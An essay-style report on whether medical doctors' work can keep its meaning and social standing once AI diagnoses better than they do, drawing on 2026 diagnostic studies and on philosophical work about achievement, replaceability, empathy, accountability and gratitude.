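# Whether the Meaning and Social Standing of Work Can Survive Automation: The Case of Medical Doctors

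## The question, and what doctors and machines now do

Medicine has long been the standard example of work that gives people more than a wage. Doctors earn well, patients thank them, the public ranks them near the top of most lists of occupations, and many of them would call the job a vocation. Much of this rests on a skill that few other people have. AI systems now match or beat doctors at much of that skill, especially diagnosis, and at some of the talking that goes with it. So it is an open question whether a job can keep its meaning and social standing once a machine does it better. Doctors make a good test case because the result matters so much to patients that they have every reason to choose the more accurate option, but the contact between doctor and patient is about as personal as paid work gets.

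### The parts of a consultation

In an ordinary visit, a woman of 58 goes to her family doctor after three weeks of tightness in her chest. The doctor asks when it started, what brings it on and what runs in the family (the history), then listens to her heart and lungs and presses on her breastbone (the examination). The doctor works out what could be causing the tightness and orders a test or two (the diagnosis), weighs a tablet against a referral (the treatment choice), and tells her what it probably is and what to watch for (the explanation). She is frightened because her brother died of a heart attack, and the doctor takes a minute to talk with her about it (the comfort). The doctor then writes the note and the referral letter (the paperwork), and by signing them agrees to answer for all of this if it turns out to be wrong (the responsibility). The patient experiences all eight tasks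 as one event, which is partly why people find it hard to say exactly what they value in it.

AI now does several of these tasks. Software can take a history by conversation, propose diagnoses, draft a treatment plan, explain its reasoning in plain language and write up the result. It can also write kind sentences, though whether they comfort anyone when they come from a machine is a separate question. It cannot yet press on a breastbone in a family doctor's office. People also remain responsible for care. In the clinic studies described below, a human clinician saw every patient and made the decisions.

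### Microsoft's test

The best-known figures come from a study published in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026, which prompted Microsoft AI's company post *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Microsoft AI's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

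*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test, which runs in turns. The system starts with a short case summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. At each turn it can ask a question, order a medical test or commit to a diagnosis. A second program, the "gatekeeper", replies from the full case file and invents a realistic result for any test the file doesn't cover. Once the system commits, a third program grades its diagnosis against the true one on a scale of 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. Each medical test ordered also adds to a running bill. MAI-DxO works by simulating a panel of clinical experts who work on the case together, with an "orchestrator" to organise them.

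This is a much better test than the multiple-choice exams that came before it. Dominic King, who runs the health unit at Microsoft AI, said in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026): "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." His complaint also applies to SDBench, though less strongly. Each case there opens with a summary, and all later information comes from a file that clinicians filled after examining the patient and taking the history. The simulation doesn't include patients who are frightened or forget to mention relevant details.

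The doctors in the comparison were also weaker than a hospital team would be. They were generalists, and Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) calls it an important catch that they were not specialists working together on difficult cases. The journal's cases were selected to be hard, and a model may have read some of the published ones in training. Prior exposure is less of a concern for the emergency cases, which come from de-identified hospital records under restricted access. On those cases the machine's lead shrinks from 47 percentage points to 33, mostly because the doctors do better on easier material, while the machine's score hardly changes. A 33-point lead is still very large, and it would be rash to assume that a fairer comparison would erase it. The study has no data on whether any patient would have recovered sooner.

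Other work from 2026 mostly supports this. A separate study in *Science*, summarised in epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), found that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, consistently outperformed physicians on hard diagnostic reasoning, including real emergency department cases. The main contrary evidence concerns the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms before the tests come back. Arya Rao and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* that language models did well at the final diagnosis but worse at drawing up that list, according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). However, they tested the models with web search and reasoning disabled, as Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* notes, so the result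 is weak evidence about the systems hospitals would buy.

### Real clinics

Results from real patients are less dramatic. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested Google's AMIE system in a Boston primary care practice. One hundred adults with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. It took their history, offered possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, and wrote a summary for the clinician. A physician watched every chat live, with instructions to stop it if the patient was at risk or badly upset. No supervisor had to stop a chat, but they stepped in with a remark three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming.

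Eight weeks later, the researchers reviewed the charts of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis, or something very close, in 90% of cases, and the first diagnosis listed was right in 56%. Physicians who did not know whether the AI or a clinician had produced the work rated the two sets of lists about equally. Their ratings of how appropriate and safe the treatment plans were did not differ significantly either, but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

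The tie is hard to interpret. The clinicians, unlike AMIE, could examine the patient. They had also received AMIE's transcript and suggested diagnoses before the visit, although in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they had not had a chance to read it. Their lists were therefore not fully independent of AMIE's. The patients were paid volunteers, younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, and the study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. Two people dropped out for those reasons, when it emerged during the chat that the complaint on their chart was not what they really wanted to discuss.

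The cost finding also seems to conflict with Microsoft's, since KSL reports that work-ups designed by MAI-DxO cost less than those of human doctors. Both results can be true, because SDBench prices the tests that a system orders in a simulation, while the Boston reviewers judged whole plans for individual patients at one clinic. Google also had not built AMIE to save money.

A trial in Kenya tested whether patients do better, which diagnostic scores don't measure. Penda Health, a Nairobi social enterprise, has 16 clinics and more than 1,000 patient visits a day, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Its clinicians use a tool called AI Consult, which checks their notes. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had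 a cold. A yellow box on her screen advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The case shows how finely the work can be divided between software that flags a warning sign and a clinician who finds the murmur with a stethoscope.

Despite cases like that one, the randomised trial found no significant change in treatment failure after 14 days across nearly 10,000 patient encounters, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026). An earlier study in Penda's clinics had found fewer documented errors. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, identifies the model behind the tool as GPT-4o, which is now old, and a newer one might do better. Most people who visit a primary care clinic may also recover within two weeks whatever anyone does,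 in which case neither human nor machine advice could change the failure rate much. Either way, the trial tested advice to clinicians, so it does not show how a machine would perform in their place.

### What the scores leave out

All of these figures concern outcome value, which is the worth of the result alone, such as a correct diagnosis. Process value is the worth people place on how something happens, or on who does it, apart from the result. The woman with the tight chest places process value on her own doctor if she would rather hear the news from that doctor than from an equally accurate program, even when nothing about her health depends on the choice. If she prefers the doctor only because she thinks the doctor is more often right, she is valuing the outcome, and her preference should fade as she learns of the evidence.

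In this report, meaningful work is work that the worker has good reason to find worthwhile for more than its pay. This differs from feeling that the work is meaningful, and a worker can have either without the other. A physician in 1800 who bled patients with complete conviction had the feeling but little good reason for it, at least where the bleeding was concerned. An exhausted emergency doctor finishing a night shift may have excellent reasons to find the work worthwhile and still feel nothing. A calling is work that someone regards as central to who they are and as a service to others, as well as a living.

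Occupational prestige is how highly the public ranks an occupation, which researchers usually measure with survey ratings. A profession is an occupation with licensed control over its own work. The law reserves certain acts for its members, who largely decide who may join and what counts as good practice. Licensing can keep doctors employed and well paid long after they have lost their lead in skill, but it can't make anyone admire them.

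### Three questions that people run together

The worry about doctors and AI involves three separate questions: whether patients want a human, whether doctors would still find the work worthwhile, and whether society would still honour it. People often argue as if an answer to one settled the others. For example, they commonly say that "patients will always want the human touch, so doctors will be fine", without explaining why what patients want would also give doctors what they need.

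Suppose that in some later decade software makes every diagnosis in a family practice and is right more often than its doctor ever was. Patients still ask for her by name because she sits with them and remembers their children. Her patient list is full and her income is good, so she need not fear a loss of demand. But the public no longer defers to her as someone who knows what others don't. People like her much as they like other kind people in caring jobs. Whether she finds the work worthwhile depends on what drew her to it. She has lost the best part of her day if it was the puzzle of diagnosis, but she may be happier than before if it was the company of people in trouble.

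The opposite answers are also possible. The law might require a pathologist to sign every machine reading of a tissue sample. No patient would ever have asked for him, and he would spend his working day agreeing with a computer. His title would still impress people, because reputations change slowly.

The questions are still connected. Patients' gratitude can help make the work feel worthwhile, and high standing helps draw able people into medical school. Only evidence can show how strong these causal links are.

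### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single method can answer all three questions. Philosophers can work out what would count as a good reason to find a job worthwhile, and whether being outdone by a machine removes that reason, but they can't determine by argument how many doctors would become discouraged. Economists can model what happens to jobs and wages if people value human service by a given amount, but they have to assume that amount.

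The cleanest way to study what patients want is the label experiment, in which people judge the same content after being told that a human or an AI produced it, so any difference must come from the label. However, the participants are usually healthy volunteers reading about an imaginary illness. Surveys that ask people to choose between, for example, a cheaper AI appointment and a more expensive human one can estimate how much they would pay for their preference, but nobody actually pays. Records of real use show what people actually did, but their choices reflect cost and access as well as preference. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash at two in the morning may have had no doctor to ask.

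Doctors' testimony is the most direct source on what makes their work worthwhile today. It is a weaker guide to how they would feel after a change they have not lived through, and they have an obvious interest in the answer. Studies of other workers who have lost their tasks or jobs record what people actually experienced. But those workers often lost pay as well as their usefulness, and a study must be carefully designed to separate the effects of the two losses.

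Prestige surveys can track an occupation's rank over decades, but the ratings do not show why people gave them. A public that ranks doctors highly may be honouring their skill, income, long training or kindness. Historical cases are the only evidence that covers the whole course of events, from the arrival of the machine to the death of the last people who remembered the trade without it. However, there are not many cases, writers tend to pick the ones that suit their argument, and few of the trades involved both required a licence and served frightened people.

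## Whether a doctor's work keeps its meaning when a machine does it better

Whether doctors would still have good reason to find their work worthwhile depends on what it gives them besides pay. Philosophers have mostly approached this question by listing the goods people get from a job. A machine that diagnoses better than a doctor would take away some of these goods and barely affect others.

### What work gives besides money

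Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, name four such goods. Excellence means developing a skill and accomplishing things with it. Social contribution means doing something useful for society. Community means doing things together with people who are more or less one's equals, and recognition is the regard of others. Money can't buy these goods, and most people spend so much of their lives at work that they would struggle to find them anywhere else.

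A job can supply one of the goods of work without the others. Gheaus and Herzog describe a lonely gravedigger who knows that society needs her work but has no colleagues, no recognition and no sense of mastering anything. They leave open which combination of goods makes work meaningful.

The family doctor whose software makes every diagnosis, and is right more often than she ever was, keeps her community as long as the practice keeps its nurses and partners. Her recognition depends on what patients and the public think, which may have little to do with what she now does. Gheaus and Herzog define excellence as a relation between the worker and the work, regardless of how anyone else performs, so a better machine does not directly remove it. Her skill had worth even though she was never the best diagnostician in the country. But if she stops working cases out for herself, in a few years she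 may no longer be able to.

The remaining good, contribution, is the most at risk and probably the most important in medicine. *Good Work* criticises Gheaus and Herzog for giving it too little weight, arguing that most people want self-realisation at work only if they also want part of their lives to be about the good of others. A surgeon who loved stitching but did not care whether the patients lived would seem to have missed the point of the job. So good colleagues and interesting work could not compensate a doctor who no longer helped anyone.

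In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre distinguished between the internal and external goods of a "practice", by which he meant a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, such as chess, farming or medicine. People can get its internal goods only by taking part in it or in something very like it, whereas they can get external goods, such as money and fame, in many other ways. His example is a child who plays chess only to win sweets, and so has every reason to cheat. Once the child enjoys the strategy for its own sake, cheating would spoil what the child wants from the game. Humanum Review's *What Constitutes Good Work* uses the same distinction to explain what is good about work apart from pay.

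One of medicine's internal goods is the pleasure of working out a diagnosis, such as realizing that a rash, a swollen knee and a holiday in Connecticut add up to Lyme disease. Doctors can still enjoy this when a machine does it better, just as people still enjoy chess although computers beat all of them. But diagnosis differs from chess because doing it badly can harm someone else. If a patient would do better without the doctor's reasoning, the doctor can still practice it for pleasure on old case files, but not on that patient.

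### The achievement gap

*Automation, work and the achievement gap* (Danaher and Nyholm, 2020) describes more precisely what people lose when a machine does their work better. It begins with Lee Sedol, the South Korean Go champion who lost 4–1 to the program AlphaGo in 2016. Lee retired three years later, saying that even if he became number one, he would not be at the top.

Danaher and Nyholm judge how great an achievement is by four variables:

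- how valuable the result is
- how far the person caused it, other than by luck
- how much effort, time or other cost the person put in
- how voluntarily the person acted

Automation has little effect on whether people act voluntarily, but it tends to lower the other three. An "achievement gap" opens where people could once achieve something at work but no longer can.

The size of the gap depends on how people and machines divide the work. Danaher and Nyholm think that people have the most opportunity for achievement when they make the plan and the machine carries it out, though even then they can lose something. People lose more when they only keep the machine running, or when the work becomes "order-following", in which the machine plans and the human obeys. For example, an Amazon warehouse worker may walk a route that an algorithm has chosen.

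Diagnostic software pushes doctors out of the planning role they like to imagine for themselves, because it takes over the thinking and leaves the examining, prescribing and signing to people. The Kenyan clinical officer who found the baby's heart murmur was partly in this position. Hearing it with her own trained ear was a real achievement, but the software had prompted her to listen for it.

Scripter (2024) replies in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, using doctors as the main example. Diagnosis serves the larger aim of healing people. If a doctor correctly identified rare cancers but all her patients died soon afterwards, nobody would celebrate her diagnoses. So software that helps a rural doctor in West Virginia diagnose as well as a specialist in Boston may remove the specialist's advantage, but it lets many more doctors heal people. Scripter calls this "achievement spread".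 In an "achievement swap", the machine frees a doctor's time for other difficult tasks, such as surgery, teaching patients about their illness or consoling them.

Scripter also considers an objection based on an imagined "Miracle Healer" who cures any disease by touching the patient with a finger. She does enormous good, but her cures are hard to call an achievement because they take no effort. If AI makes healing that easy, doctors will heal more people without achieving more. Scripter answers that medicine consists of many tasks, and when diagnosis becomes easy, the others stay hard.

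This answer holds only as long as the other tasks stay hard and people still do them. Scripter limits it to the near and middle term, and AI systems already take histories and draft treatment plans. Achievement spread also has a weakness when judged by Danaher and Nyholm's own variables. A rural doctor who passes on a machine's diagnosis takes part in more cures than before but contributes less to each one. Whether she has achieved more depends on how much of the remaining work is hers. Achievement swaps depend on what the employer does with the time saved. A clinic could let her spend longer with each frightened patient, or it could use the time to have her see more people.

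### The replaceability argument

A simpler worry about replaceability underlies the achievement gap. A worker is replaceable if, without them, someone or something else would do the task at least as well.

1. A doctor's work is meaningful only if it contributes something to patients.
2. A replaceable doctor contributes little or nothing, because patients would do as well or better without her.
3. Once a machine diagnoses better than she does, the doctor is replaceable.
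4. So her work has lost its meaning.

The philosopher Saul Smilansky raised a version of this worry long before it concerned software. His "paradox of beneficial retirement", quoted in Philosophy, et cetera's *Beneficent Retirement and Academic Successorships* (2020), is that for very many people the best professional act now available is to quit, since someone better would probably replace them. The publisher's description of his book *10 moral paradoxes* includes the question of whether half of all competent doctors ought to retire promptly. In *Contribution, Replaceability and the Meaning of Our Lives* (2021), Smilansky applies the idea to meaning as well as duty. He finds the ideal of doing good that nobody else would have done both very threatening and potentially very important to a meaningful life.

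*Must I Retire Now?* (Marginal Revolution, 2005) gives an economist's answer to the retirement paradox. If the better doctors take the harder cases, the weaker ones still have useful work to do and nobody needs to retire. This answer depends on good doctors being scarce. It is less convincing when software outperforms doctors, because a health system can run as many copies as it can pay for and give them the easy cases too.

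**Does meaning require contribution?** Many philosophers, including Dietz (2023) in *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?*, think that a good life includes making a positive difference. But Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The Meaning of Life, Equality and Eternity*, hold that a life has meaning if the person spends it intentionally producing what has value "for ourselves or others". On that view, a doctor who studies difficult cases for the love of it has some meaning in her life even if no patient benefits. Similarly, Danaher and Nyholm think that Lee Sedol's victories at Go had roughly neutral value for the world but still deserve praise for the excellence they displayed.

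So the premise is false as a claim about all work, but it is much more plausible for work done on other people's bodies. Patients come to get well, and a doctor who treats them without helping them has no good reason to be there.

A doctor can contribute something even if another doctor would have done the same work. If being replaceable made the work meaningless, very little medicine would ever have been meaningful. Medical schools turn away many capable applicants, and if any particular doctor had chosen law instead, one of those applicants would have taken the place and treated most of the same patients about as well. Few people conclude that the doctor who did treat them contributed nothing. Similarly, when a child falls into a pond and two adults are standing beside it, the one who jumps in has saved the child's life, even though the other would have done so a second later.

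What a person brings about can matter even if that person is not unique or indispensable. Lederman's *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* has an example that supports this. If it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life any worse, because he was still the one who relieved the suffering.

This reply works when the replacement would have been about equally good, but not when it would have been better. Suppose a lifeboat is already closer to the child, and the swimmer waves it away so that she can make the rescue herself, more slowly and with a greater chance of failing. Even if she saves the child, it would be strange to thank her. A doctor who insists on making diagnoses that a more accurate machine is ready to make is more like this swimmer than the one at the pond. The fact that one doctor can ordinarily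 replace another is therefore a poor guide to what happens when machines surpass doctors.

A doctor who works out a rare disease from a few odd clues has done something impressive for a human being, even if a computer could have done it better. People admire marathon runners in the same way, although a car would cover the distance in half an hour. The doctor's skill still deserves respect, but that doesn't give her a reason to use it on patients when a machine would do better. Danaher and Nyholm point out that people cannot earn extra praise by making a task harder for no good reason, and turning off an available machine looks like a case of that.

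Lederman, following the philosopher Bernard Suits, describes "artificial projects", in which people choose to overcome obstacles they don't need to face. Diagnosis without a machine could become one. Doctors might compete at it or teach it for the mental discipline. It could be a fine hobby, but it would not give them back what they had before, a difficult skill that sick people needed.

The claim that a machine makes the doctor replaceable assumes that both supply the same thing. This is reasonable for a diagnosis, since a correct one is equally correct whoever or whatever makes it. It is less clear for care. Someone whose father has died does not want a friend to send a more eloquent stranger to the funeral, because part of what the friend gives is being there. If a doctor's attention works like this, no machine can do that part of the job better, because it would be providing something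 different.

Lederman thinks something like this may be true of everyday care. The needs are often small, so the value of people helping each other could outweigh the benefit of having a robot do it better. He contrasts this with Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has solved the practical problems. Bostrom suggests that loving parents might hand over even the raising of their children to robots, because a robot would never lose its temper and a parent would be selfish to get in the way. They disagree about whether a parent's attention is a means to the child's welfare or a part of it.

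Unlike a parent or a friend, a doctor may see 20 people in a day, and she is there because it is her job. Paid attention from a near-stranger seems likely to have some of the value of a friend's attention, but far from all of it. What patients value is a separate question with its own evidence. Even if attention matters a great deal, the reply shows only how a caring job could stay meaningful, not why the job should be a doctor's. A nurse, a chaplain or a patient volunteer can give attention too, and none of them needs ten years of training in diagnosis.

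The replaceability argument therefore doesn't prove that the whole job loses its meaning, because diagnosis is only part of the work and the argument leaves out whatever is good about human attention. But the argument is much stronger than its critics tend to admit when it is applied only to diagnosis. If a machine is clearly more accurate and the doctor adds nothing to its answer, she no longer contributes by diagnosing.

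### What medicine is for

Some people would say that a doctor should be glad when a machine does her work better than she does. If her aim is her patients' health, anything that serves it better is good news by her own standards, including a machine that takes over her favourite task.

Suppose that 1,000 patients come to a clinic, and that the doctor diagnoses 80% of them correctly while the machine gets 90% right. If the doctor resisted using the machine, 100 more patients would be misdiagnosed.

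| Who diagnoses (invented figures) | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 800 | 200 |
| The machine | 900 | 100 |

If the clinic leaves diagnosis to the doctor so that her work stays meaningful, 100 more patients get a wrong diagnosis. Many of them would recover anyway, but if one in ten came to serious harm, ten people would be badly injured so that she could keep her role. It is hard to imagine her explaining this to them. She has a fair claim on her employer or on society to a decent living and some satisfaction in her career, but that claim should not be met by letting these ten patients come to harm.

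Lederman makes the point more sharply, asking what narcissism could be stranger than regretting the end of other people's disease because it takes away one's chance to be a hero. The same difficulty arises elsewhere in ethics, because much that people admire, such as courage and devotion to the sick, is a response to something bad. *Thinking Big, Thinking Small* (Lang 2009), a review of Smilansky's work on moral paradoxes, suggests that people can value these responses for their own sake without valuing them unconditionally. Nobody would choose a world with disease and devoted doctors over a world with neither. By the same reasoning, a doctor can be proud of her diagnostic skill and still refuse to preserve errors just to give that skill a use.

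The argument fails in several situations. The simplest is when the doctor and the machine together do better than the machine alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she reviews all the machine's answers, corrects 30 of its 100 mistakes and wrongly overrules 20 of its correct answers. The clinic now gets 910 patients right, 10 more than the machine would alone, so her work still helps patients. If she instead corrects 20 mistakes and overrules 50 correct answers, the clinic gets 870 right, and 30 fewer patients receive a correct diagnosis because she insisted on reviewing the answers. Testing is needed to find out whether a doctor's review helps, and the result may change with each new model.

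A machine that is right 90% of the time overall may still do badly on patients unlike those in its training data, and a clinic may need people who can diagnose when the system goes down. These would be good reasons for doctors to practice diagnosis regularly, as pilots practice manual flying, but they would not justify having doctors make routine diagnoses that the machine makes more accurately.

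The most interesting exception is where the human encounter is part of the good that medicine provides. The table counts only diagnoses. If the woman with the tight chest also benefits from hearing the news from a person who knows about her brother, then a clinic that replaced the whole visit with the machine could make 100 fewer errors and still give some patients worse care. Most of the time, though, the machine can make the diagnosis and the doctor can sit down with the patient and explain it. The exception is therefore a reason to keep the doctor's conversation with the patient, but it doesn't weaken the case against the doctor making the diagnosis.

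It would also protect diagnosis, but only where the two are inseparable, for instance if a patient would tell only a human being what was wrong. This is most likely in psychiatry. Even there the claim needs evidence, because in the Boston trial of Google's AMIE, two people's real concerns emerged while they chatted with the machine.

A doctor who welcomes the machine may still lose something, and she can be sad about the change while believing it is right. Lederman compares the loss of work to the slow death of the dialects in his in-laws' Alpine valley, where a single village had several words for the stages of a chestnut. Even the old people do not want to return to the poverty in which those words were useful, but they still grieve for the words.

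### Whether other goods can make up the loss

If doctors did lose much of what made their work worthwhile, they might find as much or more elsewhere. John Danaher, who helped to describe the achievement gap, is optimistic about this. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he writes, as Lederman quotes him, "Work is bad for most people most of the time." Danaher defines work as using skills for economic reward, and he thinks people could find excellence, community and status in hobbies and volunteering instead if jobs took up less of their time. *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* reaches the milder conclusion that a life without paid work loses some specific sources of meaning but can still be meaningful enough.

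Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, accepts that there are many good things to do outside work but argues that people who lose their jobs may not be able to find meaning in them. Meaning is "embedded", because a society built around jobs treats people without one as failures, whatever else they do. It is also "thick", in that people build it up over years through commitments that become part of who they are. A displaced designer can't simply decide to care about music instead, and may lack the training to get much out of it. Scripter calls this the "accessibility problem". A source of meaning can exist, and even be a better one, but still be of no use to a particular person.

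A "meaning whack" is the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life, and a "meaning wipe" is the loss of a whole kind of source, such as a skill or a role. A radiologist whose hospital closes suffers a meaning whack, but she can look for the same work in another city. If machines take over reading scans everywhere, she suffers a meaning wipe, because she can't find that work anywhere.

This account explains convincingly why a loss can hurt even when replacements exist, but it doesn't show how many people would fail to recover. Scripter relies on philosophical theories of identity and on examples such as middle-aged people in publishing and advertising whose careers have collapsed, and accepts that some adaptable people will manage easily. Studies of workers who have lost their jobs or their usefulness are a better guide to that number. Scripter also writes mainly about unemployment,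 whereas many doctors might keep their jobs and lose only the part they trained hardest for. Keeping the title, the colleagues and the routine should make that loss easier to bear.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly write about different people. Scripter writes about a transition in which most people still work, and grants that work need not be central to meaning in every society. Bostrom's most hopeful pages are about a world in which nobody has needed a job for a long time, so people born into it would have no lost career to mourn.

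Danaher's optimism fits doctors less well than most workers. His case against work rests on problems such as rigid hierarchies and limited autonomy, and a senior doctor has more control over her day than most employees. He also worries that AI could eventually cut people off from much of the moral and intellectual life outside work, leaving them mainly games and the enjoyment of beauty. That might be a clear improvement on a cubicle job. But a doctor would be giving up work that combined solving hard intellectual problems with helping strangers in urgent need, and it is hard to think of a game that offers both.

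Age makes a large difference too. A student who enters medical school knowing that machines diagnose better can build a life around the parts of medicine that remain, or choose something else. A diagnostician of 62 already has most of her achievements behind her, and automation can't undo them. The hardest position may be that of doctors in between, such as an American who started medical school in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and may still be training as a specialist today.

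## Reasons a patient may have for wanting a human doctor

A patient who knows that a machine would diagnose her more accurately might still have good reasons to want a human doctor. The economist Daniel Susskind offers a way to sort these reasons. He argues that even if machines did every economically useful task more productively than people, three limits to automation would still leave people some work.

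### Three limits to automation

"General equilibrium limits" exist because leaving anyone idle is wasteful. In Susskind's example, the footballer Lionel Messi should leave knitting to others even if he is the world's fastest knitter, because knitting would take time away from football.

The same reasoning applies to doctors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a computer can produce either 60 diagnoses or 12 long conversations in an hour, while a doctor can manage 3 diagnoses or 1 conversation. The computer gives up five diagnoses for each conversation, while the doctor gives up only three. So the doctor should talk and the computer should diagnose, although the computer is better at both. However, Susskind warns that wages for such leftover tasks could fall to zero. This limit also doesn't depend on what patients want, since the doctor would be talking to them only because the computer's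 time was more useful for diagnosis.

"Preference limits" apply where people would like a human to do a task, and "moral limits" apply where they believe a human ought to do it. Wanting to hear bad news from a human doctor is a preference. The belief that it is wrong for a machine to decide when to switch off a ventilator is a moral one, and someone who holds it would apply it to other patients too.

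Susskind divides preferences for human work into three kinds: aesthetic taste, as for hand-made furniture; enjoyment of human achievement, as in chess; and the wish for empathy. The first two matter little in medicine, since a patient can admire a doctor's brilliant diagnosis without wanting a human diagnosis for herself if it is less reliable.

Susskind also warns that professionals often confuse a traditional process with the outcome people want from it. Shoppers used to get a friendly cashier, but most only wanted to pay. Doctors similarly say that the personal touch is critical for an accurate diagnosis, a claim about outcomes that a more accurate machine with no personal touch would refute. Even a patient who knows that a human will not improve the result could still have at least four reasons to want one. She may want someone who feels with her, someone to hold responsible, the company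 of another mortal, or someone to thank.

### Someone who feels with her

Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person feels, while affective empathy is feeling some of it oneself. A program can recognise that the woman with the tight chest is frightened because her brother died of a heart attack, and it can reply kindly. In experiments reported in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), readers rated AI-written relationship advice above human advice for cognitive empathy. Susskind thinks that machines have made no progress on affective empathy, and he expects none unless they become conscious in some sense. A dying man who wants someone to share his distress as well as manage it can't get that from a machine that feels nothing.

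It also isn't clear how often human doctors feel affective empathy for their patients. A busy doctor can't share every patient's distress, and a surgeon probably shouldn't try. Much of what patients receive may be cognitive empathy and good manners. Affective empathy is therefore a reason to want a doctor who feels it, rather than just any human doctor, and patients can't be sure of getting one.

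Charlotte Blease, a health informatics researcher and former philosophy lecturer, makes a wider case against idealising human doctors. In *Dr. Bot*, Blease (2025) describes them as overstretched and prone to racial, class and social biases that affect patients' care. In a summary of the book, *Could AI Save More Lives Than a Real Doctor?*, Blease adds that misdiagnosis and error cause many deaths, and that doctors have too little time to keep up with research. In *Book review*, Lehman (2025), a retired family doctor, doesn't think Blease is laughing at doctors.

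Blease's case especially weakens empathy as a reason for wanting a human doctor, because human sympathy is uneven. People feel more for those close to them than for strangers, and a patient whose doctor doesn't warm to her may get little sympathy and worse treatment. The fair comparison is between the machine and the doctor she would actually see, who may be a tired stranger with only ten minutes for the appointment.

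Machines can be biased too. *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2023) cites a widely used algorithm that helped decide which patients got extra care. Correcting its racial bias would have raised the share of Black patients in the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. Bias is therefore a reason to find out how well the doctor and the machine each treat patients like oneself, but not a general reason to choose either one.

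### Someone to hold responsible

A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis usually wants more than a corrected one. She may want an explanation, an apology, compensation, or some assurance that the person at fault will face consequences. A program can generate the words of an apology, but this does not amount to anyone accepting blame.

English negligence law still assesses the conduct of a person. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, notes that courts don't treat every wrong diagnosis as negligent. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, and *Bolitho* (1997) adds that this opinion must have a logical basis. Berz argues that a machine's better average performance does not by itself oblige a doctor to follow it. The doctor has that duty only when her institution has endorsed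 the tool and she has enough information to judge its output. Until then, courts judge her by what a reasonable doctor could understand and act on.

This protects the doctor's role as the accountable decision-maker, but it may not give patients much. If she signs answers she cannot check, she only gives them someone to blame. Berz would move part of the burden to the people who design, approve and endorse the system, which seems fairer. It also shows that patients can have accountability without a human diagnostician. A hospital or manufacturer can investigate a mistake and pay for it, probably more easily than one doctor can. But the patient could no longer confront the person who made the mistake, and for some people that would be a serious loss.

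A related argument is that a human can explain the decision. Susskind doubts that this will protect doctors for long, because a doctor pressed hard enough about a diagnosis will fall back on judgement or intuition. Ploug and Holm think explaining takes more than listing reasons, and they call it a moral act because a doctor has to judge how much a patient can take in, what she wants to know and where she is vulnerable. They expected machines to surpass doctors at diagnosis long before machines could explain in this way. AI systems now explain themselves well enough that it would be risky to base the case for human doctors on AI's inability to explain.

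### The company of another mortal being

Moral limits can also rest on solidarity. Susskind cites the philosopher John Tasioulas, who finds solidarity between a human judge and the person being judged because both have a rational nature. In medicine, it matters more that doctor and patient both have bodies that can fail. The doctor who tells the woman about her heart could also develop heart disease, and will one day be a patient. A machine can't get heart disease, though it may hold far more information about it.

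A patient may want advice from a person who will also die one day, especially when a decision has no correct answer, such as whether to have a third round of chemotherapy or go home. The doctor's mortality seems unlikely to matter when the task is interpreting a potassium level.

Solidarity between doctors and patients is easy to exaggerate, though. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) describes the typical encounter as one between a vulnerable person and an expert, with unequal power. A volunteer who has survived the same cancer as the patient shares much more of her situation than a healthy consultant of 35, who shares her mortality only in a rather abstract way. Solidarity is a good reason to want human company in illness, but it may be a better reason to want a fellow patient than a doctor.

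### Someone to thank

Patients often thank their doctors with great feeling. *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962) explains gratitude by how much people care about each other's intentions. If someone treads on my hand, it hurts as much whether they did it by accident or out of contempt, but I resent it only in the second case. Similarly, I have reason to be grateful if someone helps me out of goodwill, but not if the help was an unintended side effect of some other plan. Strawson calls such responses "reactive attitudes".

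He contrasts them with the "objective attitude", which means seeing somebody as a case to manage, treat or train. This attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not gratitude or resentment. Strawson was writing about attitudes to people, but people also normally take the objective attitude to software, which they test, correct and replace.

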